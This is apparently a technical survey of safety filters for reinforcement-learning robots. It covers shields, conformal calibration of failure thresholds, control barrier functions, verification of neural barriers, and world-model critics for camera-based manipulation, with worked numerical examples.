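Kwon and colleagues compared the shielded agent with an unshielded agent of the same kind, using 100 test tasks in each of five simulated environments. The tasks differed from those in training, for instance in where the obstacles were. In a small dark room, where the agent can't see goals or obstacles, the shield raised the average return from 0.62 to 0.90 and cut the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87. For a simulated four-legged robot, the cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34 and the return rose by 31%. For the running robot HalfCheetah, the cost fell by 81%, but the return also fell by 39%. They suspect the return fell because of prediction errors, which were largest for HalfCheetah.

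In two navigation environments, the shielded agent had higher costs than the other agent until the second or third episode. An agent that needs a few episodes to find the obstacles can't predict an action's cost before then. When Kwon and colleagues varied the budget, the shielded agent mostly kept its average cost within it, except at budgets close to zero. They attribute these violations to small errors in the model or critic. The soft rule may also contribute, since an action with an excess of 0.2 keeps 82% of its weight. In their tests, though, the hard filter reduced cost only slightly and inconsistently.

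The same accounting doesn't work for a fall that ends the attempt. If a fall has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05, the remaining budget stays at 0.05 until the robot falls. The rule is therefore a fixed threshold again, and risk accumulates as before if the critic assumes safe behavior later. To prevent this, the filter has to subtract the predicted extra risk of each action, as the allowance does, before any cost occurs. The soft weighting would also need rescaling, because the excess is always below 1, so even an action certain to cause a fall would have a weight of at least 0.38.

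### When the environment changes

A threshold chosen for one environment can be wrong in another. Suppose a wet floor triples the risk of every action, but a critic trained on dry floors still gives the same scores. A score of 0.03 then corresponds to a risk of 0.09. To keep the true risk of each action below 0.05, the threshold has to drop to about 0.017, preferably before the robot reaches the wet floor.

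*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes a safety layer called LILAC+ that detects the current conditions, forecasts the next ones and changes the constraints accordingly. It also compares how fast the agent must adapt with how fast it can, and tightens the constraints if the agent is likely to be too slow. Another component converts the remaining safety budget into a threshold for the current situation.

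In a simulated highway merge, LILAC+ had fewer violations than an unconstrained agent and agents with fixed constraints, and its reward was competitive. The tests included changes that were absent from training. According to Tomashevskiy, these claims depend on good estimates of the conditions and on constraints that the agent can satisfy. In the wet-floor example, a late or mistaken forecast would leave the threshold three times too high while the floor is wet.

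### Calibrating the threshold on held-out failures

A designer with recorded failures can use them to *calibrate* the critic's scores, so that they match observed frequencies and failure follows about 10% of the actions scored at 0.1. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a common correction, temperature scaling, which converts each score $p$ to $\ln(p/(1-p))$, divides by a constant fitted to held-out data, and converts back. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. The order of the scores stays the same, so a filter whose threshold also moves from 0.1 to 0.25 vetoes the same actions as before. The correction lets the designer read the threshold as an approximate probability of failure, but it doesn't make the critic better at telling safe actions from dangerous ones.

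Conformal prediction sets the threshold directly, without requiring the scores to be probabilities. Suppose the designer has 99 recorded failures that the critic never trained on. The critic scores one action that led to each failure. The designer sorts the 99 scores and puts the threshold just below the fifth smallest. If that score is 0.08, the filter vetoes every action that scores 0.08 or higher.

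Now a new dangerous action arrives. If it comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The filter misses it only if it takes one of the lowest five, which happens with probability 5/100. In general, with $n$ failures and an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, the threshold goes just below the score in position

$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor,$$

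counting from the smallest. The only condition is exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. With fewer than 19 failures, $k$ is zero for a miss rate of 5%, and the only threshold with this guarantee vetoes everything. A miss rate of 1% takes at least 99 failures.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 failures the designer might have collected. About one set in twenty contains so few hard cases that its threshold misses more than 9% of new failures. A larger set reduces this variation.

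The designer should score an action from which the robot could still have recovered. The critic usually gives a high score to the last action before a fall, so using that action would lead to a high threshold, and the filter would catch 95% of falls only when the robot could no longer prevent them. The designer should also use only one action per fall, because neighboring steps of the same fall are nearly identical.

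*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies the method to a robot that can spill what it is handling. It takes the short sequence of actions that caused each recorded spill and sets the threshold from the failure probabilities that a learned model gave those sequences. A fallback controller takes over if any predicted probability in a proposed sequence reaches the threshold. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses recorded unsafe states to warn pilots. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a fixed time ahead and compares the predicted state's distances to the nearest unsafe and safe examples. The alarm threshold caps the share of unsafe cases that the monitor misses.

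Other conformal thresholds limit false alarms instead. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) sets aside successful runs and uses them to compute a limit for each time step, so that a new successful run stays below every limit with a chosen probability. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also bounds the rate of false alarms. Such thresholds don't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of failures.

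A critic that cannot tell safe actions from unsafe ones can still satisfy either guarantee. If it scores every action at 0.3, calibration on failures puts the threshold just below 0.3, so the filter vetoes every action and misses no failures. Calibration on successes allows a threshold of 0.3, at which the monitor raises no alarms at all, and therefore no false ones. A designer therefore needs both the missed-failure rate and the false-alarm rate.

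### How the filter changes the cases

Exchangeability stops being a plausible assumption once the filter is on. If an unfiltered robot would have had 100 failures and the calibrated filter prevents 95 of them, the five that remain are the ones with low scores. Recalibrating on these five alone would sharply lower the threshold, even though the critic had performed as specified.

The proposals also change, because a task policy that learns alongside the filter moves towards actions that pass, including actions that the critic scores too low. The share of dangerous proposals that the filter misses can therefore rise well above 5%, even if the critic and threshold stay the same. A fresh calibration set should be collected from the current policy with the filter running, in a simulator or at low speed. It should include vetoed proposals, which the program can execute under those conditions to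 see whether they lead to failure.

### Correcting a learned safe set

For critics that predict a safety margin, Lin and Bansal raise the threshold above zero to allow for errors in the network. They start from a network that has learned the safe set and an accompanying policy. The exact correction is the highest learned margin of any state from which this policy fails. If that margin is +0.4 m, only states with a learned margin above 0.4 m count as safe.

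Testing every state is impossible, so a program simulates the policy from random states and estimates the correction from the failures. If a single badly misjudged state fails with a learned margin of 3 m, the correction rejects every state with a margin up to 3 m, even if all the other failures lie below 0.4 m. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) therefore allows a few observed failures inside the safe set, which weakens the guarantee.

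If the threshold is fixed beforehand, about 300 fresh random starts without a failure are enough, as with the robot's trots, to conclude with 95% confidence that the policy fails from at most 1% of the accepted states. If one start fails, the same conclusion requires 473 starts in total.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) corrects the margin itself. For each calibration state, the designer records how far the network's margin exceeds a reference value, counting underestimates as zero because they don't endanger the robot. With 99 states and a 5% error rate, the designer subtracts the fifth largest overestimate from every future margin. If that overestimate is 0.4 m, a learned margin of 0.3 m becomes −0.1 m and no longer counts as safe.

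This guarantee requires the states in operation to be exchangeable with the calibration states, and a filter again makes this doubtful. Random calibration states are spread across the safe set, but a robot whose task draws it towards danger spends much of its time at the boundary, where the filter stops it. The network's errors matter most there, and the error rate along that boundary can be much higher than 5% even when the rate over random states is 5%.

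## Learning a control barrier function

A filter that compares a safety margin with a threshold does nothing until the margin has nearly run out, and then it depends on the critic exactly where errors matter most. A control barrier function lets the filter act earlier by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. It is a function $h(s)$ that is zero or more on a set of safe states, and the filter permits only actions under which

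$$\dot h \ge -\rho\, h(s).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes over time, and $\rho$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, $h$ is large and is allowed to fall quickly. At the boundary, $h$ is not allowed to fall at all, so it cannot become negative.

Suppose a robot moves along a line towards a wall at 0, and its controller sets the velocity $u$ directly. Its position is $x$, the barrier is $h=x$, and the rate is $\rho=1$, so the condition is $u\ge -x$. At $x=0.5$, the filter changes a proposed velocity of −2 to −0.5. If the policy keeps proposing −2, the robot follows $x=0.5e^{-t}$. It is 0.18 from the wall after one second and 0.025 after three, and it never reaches the wall. A higher rate delays the intervention. With $\rho=10$, the filter would leave the velocity of −2 unchanged until the robot reached $x=0.2$.

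The survey *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the general definition. Any strictly increasing function of $h$ that is zero at zero can replace $\rho h$, and in every state at least one available action must meet the condition. Some earlier definitions required that $h$ never decrease, which would prevent the robot from ever approaching the wall. The main theorem is that a system that starts in the safe set stays there if the controller always meets the newer condition, its actions don't jump between neighboring states, and the slope of $h$ is not zero at the boundary.

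The condition also brings a system back after a disturbance. Suppose the designer places the boundary a little in front of the wall. If a gust pushes the robot 0.1 past the boundary, then $h=-0.1$ and the robot must retreat at a speed of at least 0.1. If the model leaves out a constant drift of 0.1 towards the wall, the drift would carry the robot at most 0.1 past the boundary, so the designer can allow for it by moving the boundary further from the wall. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to perturbed dynamics of this kind.

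Reinforcement learning usually works in time steps, for which Kushwaha and Biron use the condition

$$h(s') \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s), \qquad 0<\eta\le 1.$$

If $h(s)$ is zero or more, so is $h(s')$, and by the same argument $h$ stays at zero or more at every later step. A controller that updates slowly can't use the continuous condition unchanged. A robot at 0.5 that holds a velocity of −0.5 for a tenth of a second reaches 0.45, but if it does so for two seconds, it hits the wall.

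### Finding the smallest correction

For many machines the motor commands enter the dynamics linearly, as $\dot s = f(s)+B(s)a$. The first term describes what the machine does without any command, and the matrix $B$ describes the effect of the motors. The barrier's rate of change is then linear in the action too. With $w=B^\top\nabla h$ and $b=-\rho h-\nabla h\cdot f$, the filter solves

$$\min_a\; \tfrac12\|a-a_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot a\ge b.$$

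This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. With one constraint and no limits on the motors, its solution is a formula:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = a_{\text{prop}} + \frac{\max\{0,\; b-w\cdot a_{\text{prop}}\}}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

In the example, $w=1$ and $b=-0.5$, so the filter adds 1.5 to the proposed −2, giving −0.5. If the robot moves on a floor and proposes −2 towards the wall and 1 along it, the filter changes only the first number, and the robot slides along the wall instead of stopping. The safety theorem requires that small changes in the state lead to proportionately small changes in the filter's action, and Xu and colleagues give conditions under which this holds.

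The gradient correction described earlier may need up to 20 steps because an ordinary critic isn't linear in the action. The quadratic program needs only one, but the designer has to know $f$ and $B$ or learn a substitute for them.

### Why distance to the wall is not enough

Unlike the robot on the line, a car can't stop instantly. The car from the section on worst margins can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs $v^2/4$ meters to stop from speed $v$. If the barrier is the distance $x$, then $\dot h=-v$, and the brake doesn't appear in the condition. At 7 m/s and 10 m from the wall, a filter with a rate of 1 doesn't intervene, since $-7\ge-10$, but the car needs 12.25 m to stop. At that speed the condition fails only within 7 m of the wall, and because $w$ is zero, the program can't restore it by changing the action.

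Kushwaha and Biron had the same problem with a simulated drone that had to stay above a minimum altitude. Thrust changes the drone's vertical speed first and its altitude only later, so they used a weighted sum of the two as the barrier. This made the motors' influence on the barrier 40 times as large.

Such a sum gives the filter something to adjust, but it may still not account for the motors' limits. For the car, $h=x-2v$ makes the condition depend on braking. At 10 m/s and 20 m from the wall, $h=0$, so the car counts as just safe, although it needs 25 m to stop. Even at full braking, $h$ falls by 6 per second, but the condition allows no decrease when $h=0$.

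A barrier that accounts for the car's limited braking is $h=x-v^2/4$. If the car brakes at $a$, then $\dot h=-v+va/2$. Full braking makes this zero, so a permitted action exists wherever $h\ge0$. At 5 m/s and 10 m from the wall, $h=3.75$, and a filter with a rate of 1 requires braking of at least $2-2\times3.75/5=0.5$ m/s². The car therefore starts braking gently, long before it would need full braking.

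At 7 m/s and 10 m, $h=-2.25$ and the filter would need to brake at 2.64 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. Programmers often add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the condition for a large penalty so that it always returns an action. Kushwaha and Biron point out that the safety guarantee lapses whenever the slack is positive, and they report how often this happens. Their filter, which uses a learned linear model, prevented all violations on a pole-balancing task, but the HalfCheetah robot still violated constraints on 83% of steps.

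### Value functions that are already barriers

The function $x-v^2/4$ is the car's reachability value. In the undiscounted equation, a state's value never exceeds the value of the best next state, so some action always satisfies the barrier condition with a margin. The exact reachability value can therefore serve directly as a barrier.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) combine reachability analysis with control barrier functions in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*. They observe that controllers from reachability analysis can be overly conservative or switch rapidly between extreme commands, while barrier functions give smooth control but are hard to find. Their new value function builds the permitted rate of decrease into the reachability problem. For systems in which the control and the disturbance both enter linearly, a quadratic program finds the best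 action, and the safety guarantee covers disturbances up to a set limit.

However, the discount that makes reachability critics trainable can destroy the barrier property. Suppose the discount is 0.9, the current margin is 1 and the critic's value is 0.05. The discounted equation implies that the best next value is $(0.05-0.1)/0.9$, or about −0.06. The critic therefore classifies the state as safe even though every action leads to a state it classifies as unsafe. This is another reason to raise the discount towards 1 during training, and to check the states near the boundary before using such a critic as a barrier.

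The value function of an existing controller can also serve as a barrier function. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin et al., 2023) presents a method that learns the highest cost such a controller, called the nominal policy, will ever incur from each state. With the sign reversed, this is the policy's smallest future margin. It can't fall while the policy is in control, because the minimum already covers every later moment. The nominal policy's action therefore always meets the barrier condition, and since that policy respects the motor limits, the condition can always be met within them.

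A car whose nominal policy always brakes at 1 m/s² has the barrier $x-v^2/2$. At 10 m from the wall, the barrier is 2 at a speed of 4 m/s but −2.5 at 5 m/s, even though harder braking would still stop the car in time. A nominal policy that brakes gently or badly thus gives a valid barrier with a small safe set. The filter doesn't have to copy that policy's actions, though. At 4 m/s it requires only 0.5 m/s² of braking.

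So and colleagues propose the method because neural barriers are hard to train for large systems with limited actuators. They test it in simulation on systems with up to 16 state variables, the largest being an F-16 jet, and on two real quadcopters with tight input limits.

### Training a network on the barrier condition

A network can also learn the barrier without a value function. A typical training loss has three parts:

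$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\big[\max\{0,\delta-h(s)\}\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{failed}}\big[\max\{0,\delta+h(s)\}\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,(1-\eta)h(s)-h(s')\}\big].$$

The first part raises $h$ above a small buffer $\delta$ in safe states, and the second pushes it below $-\delta$ in failed ones. The third penalizes steps on which $h$ falls too fast. If $\eta=0.1$ and $h$ is 0.5, it should be at least 0.45 after the next step, so a drop to 0.4 gives a penalty of 0.05.

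The third part depends on having good actions. The barrier condition requires only that some action would work, but a recorded step shows only the result of the action taken. If a driver accelerated towards the wall, that step is no evidence that braking would have failed. Designers therefore compute this part on steps from a competent controller, or use a model of the dynamics to find the best action.

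Safe labels are harder to obtain than failed ones, because a state that hasn't failed may already be unable to avoid failure. Suppose someone labels the car at 7 m/s and 10 m from the wall as safe. Every path from there ends in the wall, so $h$ has to go from positive to negative, and the third part of the loss penalizes that wherever it happens. No network can then bring the loss to zero. It is less risky to label a state as safe only if a recording shows the system surviving for long enough afterwards, and to leave the other states that haven't failed unlabelled.

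A network that perfectly separates safe from unsafe labelled states may still fail as a barrier function, because there may be no action that keeps the system in the safe states. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) raise this objection to an earlier method that classified states without ensuring that such an action existed.

### Learning from demonstrations without failures

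When a system's dynamics are known, Robey and colleagues can learn a barrier from safe recordings alone. An expert, such as a human driver, supplies pairs of states and actions. The program draws a small ball around every recorded state and treats the union of these balls as the region where the barrier must work. It then samples points from a thin layer around this region and labels them unsafe. These points need neither an action nor an outcome, so no crashes have to be recorded.

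The network must output at least $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ at the expert's states and at most $-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ at the sampled points in the layer. It must also satisfy the barrier condition at the expert's states, and the expert's actions are evidence that this is possible.

To extend these requirements from the samples to all the points between them, the method relies on a Lipschitz constant $L$, a bound on how much the output can change per unit of distance. If every point in the layer lies within a distance $r$ of a sample, then throughout the layer

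$$h \le -\gamma_{\text{unsafe}} + L r,$$

which is negative as long as $r<\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}/L$. With $L=2$ and $\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}=0.1$, no point may be more than 0.05 from a sample. A grid that fine, measured along each axis, takes about 10 points per state variable, which makes 100 points for two variables and a million for six. The layer is thinner than the whole space, but the number of samples grows in the same way.

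The requirements also conflict. Safe and unsafe samples lie close together, so the function must be steep for its outputs on them to differ by at least $\gamma_{\text{safe}}+\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$. But a steeper function requires denser samples. A designer who sets $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ too high may find no solution, or only one with a very small safe set.

Robey and colleagues verified all the conditions of their theorem on a problem with two state variables. They also taught two simulated drones to avoid each other, first using flights by an existing barrier controller and then using flights by people playing a video game. The filter keeps the system near the demonstrations, so if the players never flew high, it will treat high altitudes as dangerous.

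The follow-up by Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, allows for errors in the dynamics model and in the system's estimate of its own state, provided the designer can bound both. It includes a test with camera images in the driving simulator CARLA.

### A horizon critic for a quadruped

For legged robots, both the dynamics and a good barrier are hard to write down. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz keep the form of the barrier filter but replace the barrier with a learned prediction of whether the robot will stay upright for the next $H$ steps.

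The critic trains on the fixed-horizon labels described earlier, here with 1 for a safe step and 0 for an unsafe one. Falls further ahead count less, by a factor of 0.95 per step, because it is less certain that the earlier state caused them. A fall 25 steps ahead has a weight of 0.28.

The classification loss alone would allow the score to jump from one step to the next. A second loss, modelled on the barrier condition, discourages this. At each step labelled safe, the score may lose at most half of its excess over a threshold of 0.5, so it may drop from 0.9 to 0.7, then to 0.6 and 0.55, but never below 0.5. According to the text, the score should fall on unsafe steps, but the printed formula is weaker. If the critic wrongly scores an unsafe state at 0.9, the formula requires the score to fall to 0.7 or less, but it allows a score of 0.3 to rise to 0.4.

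This loss makes the critic resemble a barrier, but it only penalizes violations on recorded steps and doesn't ensure that a suitable action exists in every state. The finite horizon can also cause unsafe states to be labeled safe. The car at 7 m/s and 10 m from the wall will hit it in two seconds even at full braking, but a label with a half-second horizon would count it as safe. Legged robots fall faster than that, so half a second may be enough for them.

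Five critics score each state, and the filter averages the two lowest, most pessimistic scores. The program keeps safe and unsafe steps in separate buffers and draws 80% of each batch from the unsafe one. The separate buffer preserves old failures, but drawing from it so heavily inflates the predicted risk, as with the oversampling described earlier. The score is better treated as a ranking unless the sampling is corrected for, although Ju and colleagues interpret it as a probability.

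To correct an action, the filter approximates the critic by a straight line around the proposal. Let $w$ be the slope of the score with respect to the action, $e$ the amount by which the proposal misses the required score, and $\sigma$ the spread of the five critics. The executed action is

$$a_{\text{exec}} = a_{\text{prop}} + \frac{\max\{0,e\}}{\|w\|^2+\sigma^2/1000}\,w.$$

The term with $\sigma$ is the reduction for disagreement mentioned earlier, but it has little effect with the published constant of 1,000. For a slope of 0.5 and a spread of 0.1, it reduces the correction by 0.004%. A flat critic is a greater concern, because the formula doesn't include motor limits. If the proposal misses by 0.2, a slope of 0.5 gives a correction of 0.4, but a slope of 0.05 gives about 4. If the motors accept commands only between −1 and 1, the robot can't make the larger correction and will miss the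 required score.

The slope can come from two kinds of critic. One scores states and relies on the simulator to predict the next state, and the other scores a state and action together. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the simulator's standard model predicted a drop in safety to about 0.5 when the true next state scored close to 1, which caused needless corrections. The state-action critic did better under pushes and on new terrain, so Ju and colleagues chose it for their main results, but the state-only critic did better with frequent action noise.

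The task policy learns with the filter on, and a small penalty pulls its proposed actions towards the filtered ones. All tests used a simulated Unitree Go2 robot. Ju and colleagues trained the critic on flat ground with varied physics, then tested the robot on flat and uneven ground. They either added noise with a standard deviation of half the action range or pushed the robot twice as hard as in training. They compared the method with two policies of the same kind, one without a filter and one with a neural barrier filter that looks one step ahead.

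Without a filter, the success rate collapsed even when noise was rare. Both filters prevented much of this drop, and the horizon critic did best, especially on uneven ground. Pushes caused a more gradual decline, and the three methods ranked in the same order. The paper shows these results only as curves averaged over several training runs, without numerical success rates.

It does report figures for the critic's predictions, alongside those for SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor for humanoid robots. SafeFall labels the first two thirds of a recording as safe and the last tenth of a second as unsafe.

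| Measure | Horizon critic, flat | SafeFall, flat | Horizon critic, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls predicted as safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes predicted as falls | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Accuracy | 61.6% | 62.0% | 58.0% | 54.8% |
| Average warning before a fall | 30.0 steps | 12.1 steps | 24.8 steps | 16.8 steps |

The horizon critic missed fewer falls and raised more false alarms. Its warnings came about 0.6 seconds ahead on flat ground, compared with 0.24 for SafeFall. But the accuracy figures don't match the error rates. If 8.0% of falls and 7.4% of safe episodes were misjudged, the accuracy should be about 92%. Even if both figures are shares of all episodes, it should be about 85%. Until someone explains this gap, the table is weak evidence of how good the critic is.

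The choice of horizon is also unclear. Ju and colleagues tried 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps and recommend 25 (half a second). With a horizon of 1, the robot reacted too late under strong disturbances, while a horizon of 50 made it too cautious and sometimes lowered the success rate. However, their list of settings gives a horizon of 5, which was not among the values they compared, so it is worth testing the horizon again when reimplementing the method.

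### Checking every state

A neural barrier can guarantee safety only if $h$ is negative in every failed state and, wherever $h$ is zero or more, some permitted action meets the barrier condition. Testing a million states can reveal violations of these conditions but can't rule them out between the tested points.

For machines whose commands enter linearly, the second fact simplifies. If motor $i$ accepts commands between $-\bar a_i$ and $\bar a_i$, the best action for safety sets every motor to one of its limits, and the barrier condition can be met exactly when

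$$\nabla h\cdot f+\sum_i |w_i|\,\bar a_i+\rho h\ge0.$$

For the car with $h=x-v^2/4$, this condition is $-v+v+\rho h\ge0$, which is true in every state with $h\ge0$, so one line of algebra verifies the whole safe set. The proof holds only for the braking assumed in the model. If a wet road reduces the braking to 1.8 m/s², the left side becomes $-0.1v+\rho h$, which is negative for any moving car at the boundary $h=0$.

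When a network replaces the formula, a program can bound the left side over small regions. Suppose the left side for some network is $q(x)=0.1+\max\{0,x\}-\max\{0,x-0.5\}$, and the goal is to prove that it is positive for all $x$ between 0 and 1. The first maximum lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the simplest bound is $q\ge0.1+0-0.5=-0.4$, which is too weak to show that $q$ is positive. The program therefore splits the interval in half. Between 0 and 0.5, the second maximum is zero, so $q\ge0.1$. Between 0.5 and 1, the first maximum is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.5, so again $q\ge0.1$, which completes the proof. Larger networks and more state variables require many more splits.

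A solver can instead search for a state that violates the condition. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once the solver fixes that choice for every unit, the network is linear. With 100 units there are $2^{100}$ combinations, so the solver uses bounds to rule out most of them without checking each one. If it finds a violating state, the designer can add it to the training data and train again. If the search finishes without finding one, the condition holds throughout the region.

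The proofs described in this report cover small systems. Robey and colleagues checked every condition for a system with two state variables, and the formal bounds mentioned earlier for a learned reachability critic also apply to a two-variable system. The test by So and colleagues on a 16-variable jet was a simulation, so it shows how the filter behaves only on the simulated flights.

Another option is to give the filter a structure that is easier to analyze than a general network. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, start from the predictive safety filter, which plans several steps ahead with a model and makes the smallest change to the first action that keeps the whole plan safe. For linear dynamics this is a quadratic program. They keep its form but learn the constraints:

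$$\min_y\;\tfrac12 y^\top P y+p^\top y\quad\text{subject to}\quad Hy+Ws+z\ge0.$$

The vector $y$ is the planned series of actions, and the robot executes the first one. The matrix $P$ is fixed and $p$ contains the proposal, while reinforcement learning sets $H$, $W$ and $z$. The reward penalizes violations and changes to the proposal, and it includes a bonus for leaving the proposal nearly unchanged. It also includes a bonus for every step before the episode ends, because the filter might otherwise learn to end episodes early to avoid later penalties. The solver runs for a fixed number of iterations, for example ten, which act as the layers of a network, so training can adjust the constraints through them.

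The safe set has flat sides and is described by $Gs\le q$. The certificate must show that from any state in this set, the filter's action leads to another state in the set, whatever the task policy proposes. In principle, a program could search over all states and proposals for the smallest remaining distance to a side of the set after one step. This is difficult because the program must also solve the filter's own optimization problem for each state and proposal it considers.

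Yin and colleagues remove the inner problem by replacing it with its Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a list of equations and inequalities that only an optimal plan satisfies. The resulting single problem contains products of unknowns and is still hard to solve exactly. They therefore propose a sum-of-squares relaxation, an easier problem whose answer is never above the true minimum. If the answer is zero or more, the filter is safe for every state in the set and every proposal. A negative answer is inconclusive, because the relaxation may be too loose.

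The filter can learn without a model of the dynamics, but the certificate requires an exact linear one. The certificate also assumes that the solver reaches the optimum, so the proof doesn't cover a filter that stops after ten iterations in operation. Whether an optimum exists must be checked separately. If no plan satisfies the learned constraints in some state, the search excludes that state, so it can't lower the minimum even though the filter has no valid action there.

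In simulation, the learned filter worked well on three systems with two to four state variables. On a pole-balancing cart with strong noise in the proposals, 85% of steps violated the constraints without a filter and 9.6% did with an ordinary network as the filter. The learned quadratic program had no violations in 100 episodes. The model-based filter failed in this test because its solver found no feasible plan. On this system, it also needed about 36 times as much computation per step. But Yin and colleagues report no computed certificate for any of the three systems, and their theorem doesn't cover the cart, because its simulated dynamics are nonlinear.

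## Critics for camera images and language-model text

To use a barrier function or a safety margin, a designer needs a state described by a few numbers and a rule for computing how close that state is to failure. Neither is available for a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling them. Its two cameras produce almost 400,000 numbers 15 times a second, the bag hides the sweets, and no short formula describes a spill. But a person can label images that show sweets on the table as failures, and a critic can learn from those labels.

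Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train the critic inside a world model, a network like the one that Goodall and Belardinelli used for Atari games. It predicts how a compressed description of each observation, the latent state $z$, will change after an action. Training has three parts:

1. The world model learns from recordings of the robot's observations and actions.
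2. A failure classifier learns a margin $m(z)$ from labelled images, positive for safe states and negative for failed ones.
3. A reachability critic learns from these margins, using the discounted update described earlier. The program starts from a recorded image, tries out actions in the world model, and trains the critic on the predicted latent states.

The last part causes no spills because the robot doesn't move. But the recordings must already contain some spills, or the world model can't predict them.

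The classifier's loss has the same form as the first two parts of the barrier loss in the previous section, which only separate safe states from failed ones. Its margin therefore doesn't measure how far a state is from failure, so a bag lying flat and a bag about to spill can have the same margin. The threshold is still zero in theory, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in one task and 0.3 in another to allow for errors.

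### From a simulated car to a bag of Skittles

Nakamura and colleagues measured how much accuracy a critic loses by working from images. They simulated a car that had to steer around a round obstacle, then compared two critics against a grid solution, one that received images and one that received the car's exact position. The image-based critic wrongly rated 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe, while the position-based critic wrongly rated 1.1% as safe and 0.8% as unsafe. The image-based critic's policy kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting states, six fewer than the position-based critic's policy.

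In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to push and tilt the red blocks but not to topple them. In one recorded failure, the critic's value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen. The table shows the results of 50 runs per filter.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did neither |
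|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability critic | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The risk critic used SQRL's Bellman equation with the same world model and classifier. The difference between 28% and 20% is only four runs, so chance could explain the difference in toppled blocks. Nakamura and colleagues also conclude that the risk critic is extremely sensitive to its threshold, but they give results for only one threshold of the reachability critic.

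For the physical test, they collected 1,300 recordings of the arm with the Skittles bag, including 150 demonstrations with spills, and labelled the images by hand. They then trained a task policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. Without a filter, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in four, and three of those spills were a single Skittle each. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, which suggests the filter didn't interfere with the task.

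The same filter also prevented spills when the Skittles bags were other colors or the table was covered with a black cloth. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognized the new bags as similar to the old one, but that the world model couldn't predict how they would move.

### When the world model is wrong

A world model can also make a dangerous action look safe. Seo and colleagues show this with a simulated car and a forbidden zone that the car never enters in the recordings. When the model predicts what happens if the car drives into the zone, its images show the car jumping to a safe place outside it. A critic trained on these predictions learns to treat the zone as harmless.

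Their method, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It trains $K$ networks to predict a probability distribution $p_k$ over the next latent state and measures their disagreement as

$$u = H\Big(\frac1K\sum_k p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_k H(p_k),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, both terms are equal and $u$ is zero. If each predicts a narrow range in a different place, their average is much wider than any one of them, and $u$ is large. The measure therefore responds to missing data rather than to chance in the outcome. The new margin is

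$$\min\{m(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

with a positive constant $\kappa$, so it turns negative if the classifier detects a failure or the disagreement exceeds $\epsilon$. Conformal calibration on held-out recordings sets $\epsilon$ so that familiar actions rarely count as unfamiliar.

In a simulation where an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, the task policy failed in 41% of 1,000 runs without a filter, 30% with the plain latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe overrode the policy in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the plain filter, and the share of unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%. Critics with conservative losses like those described earlier had failure rates of 33% and 41%, so general pessimism prevented fewer failures than identifying unfamiliar situations. On a real arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded motions that had toppled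 the tower, and fewer of them toppled it with UNISafe than with the plain filter.

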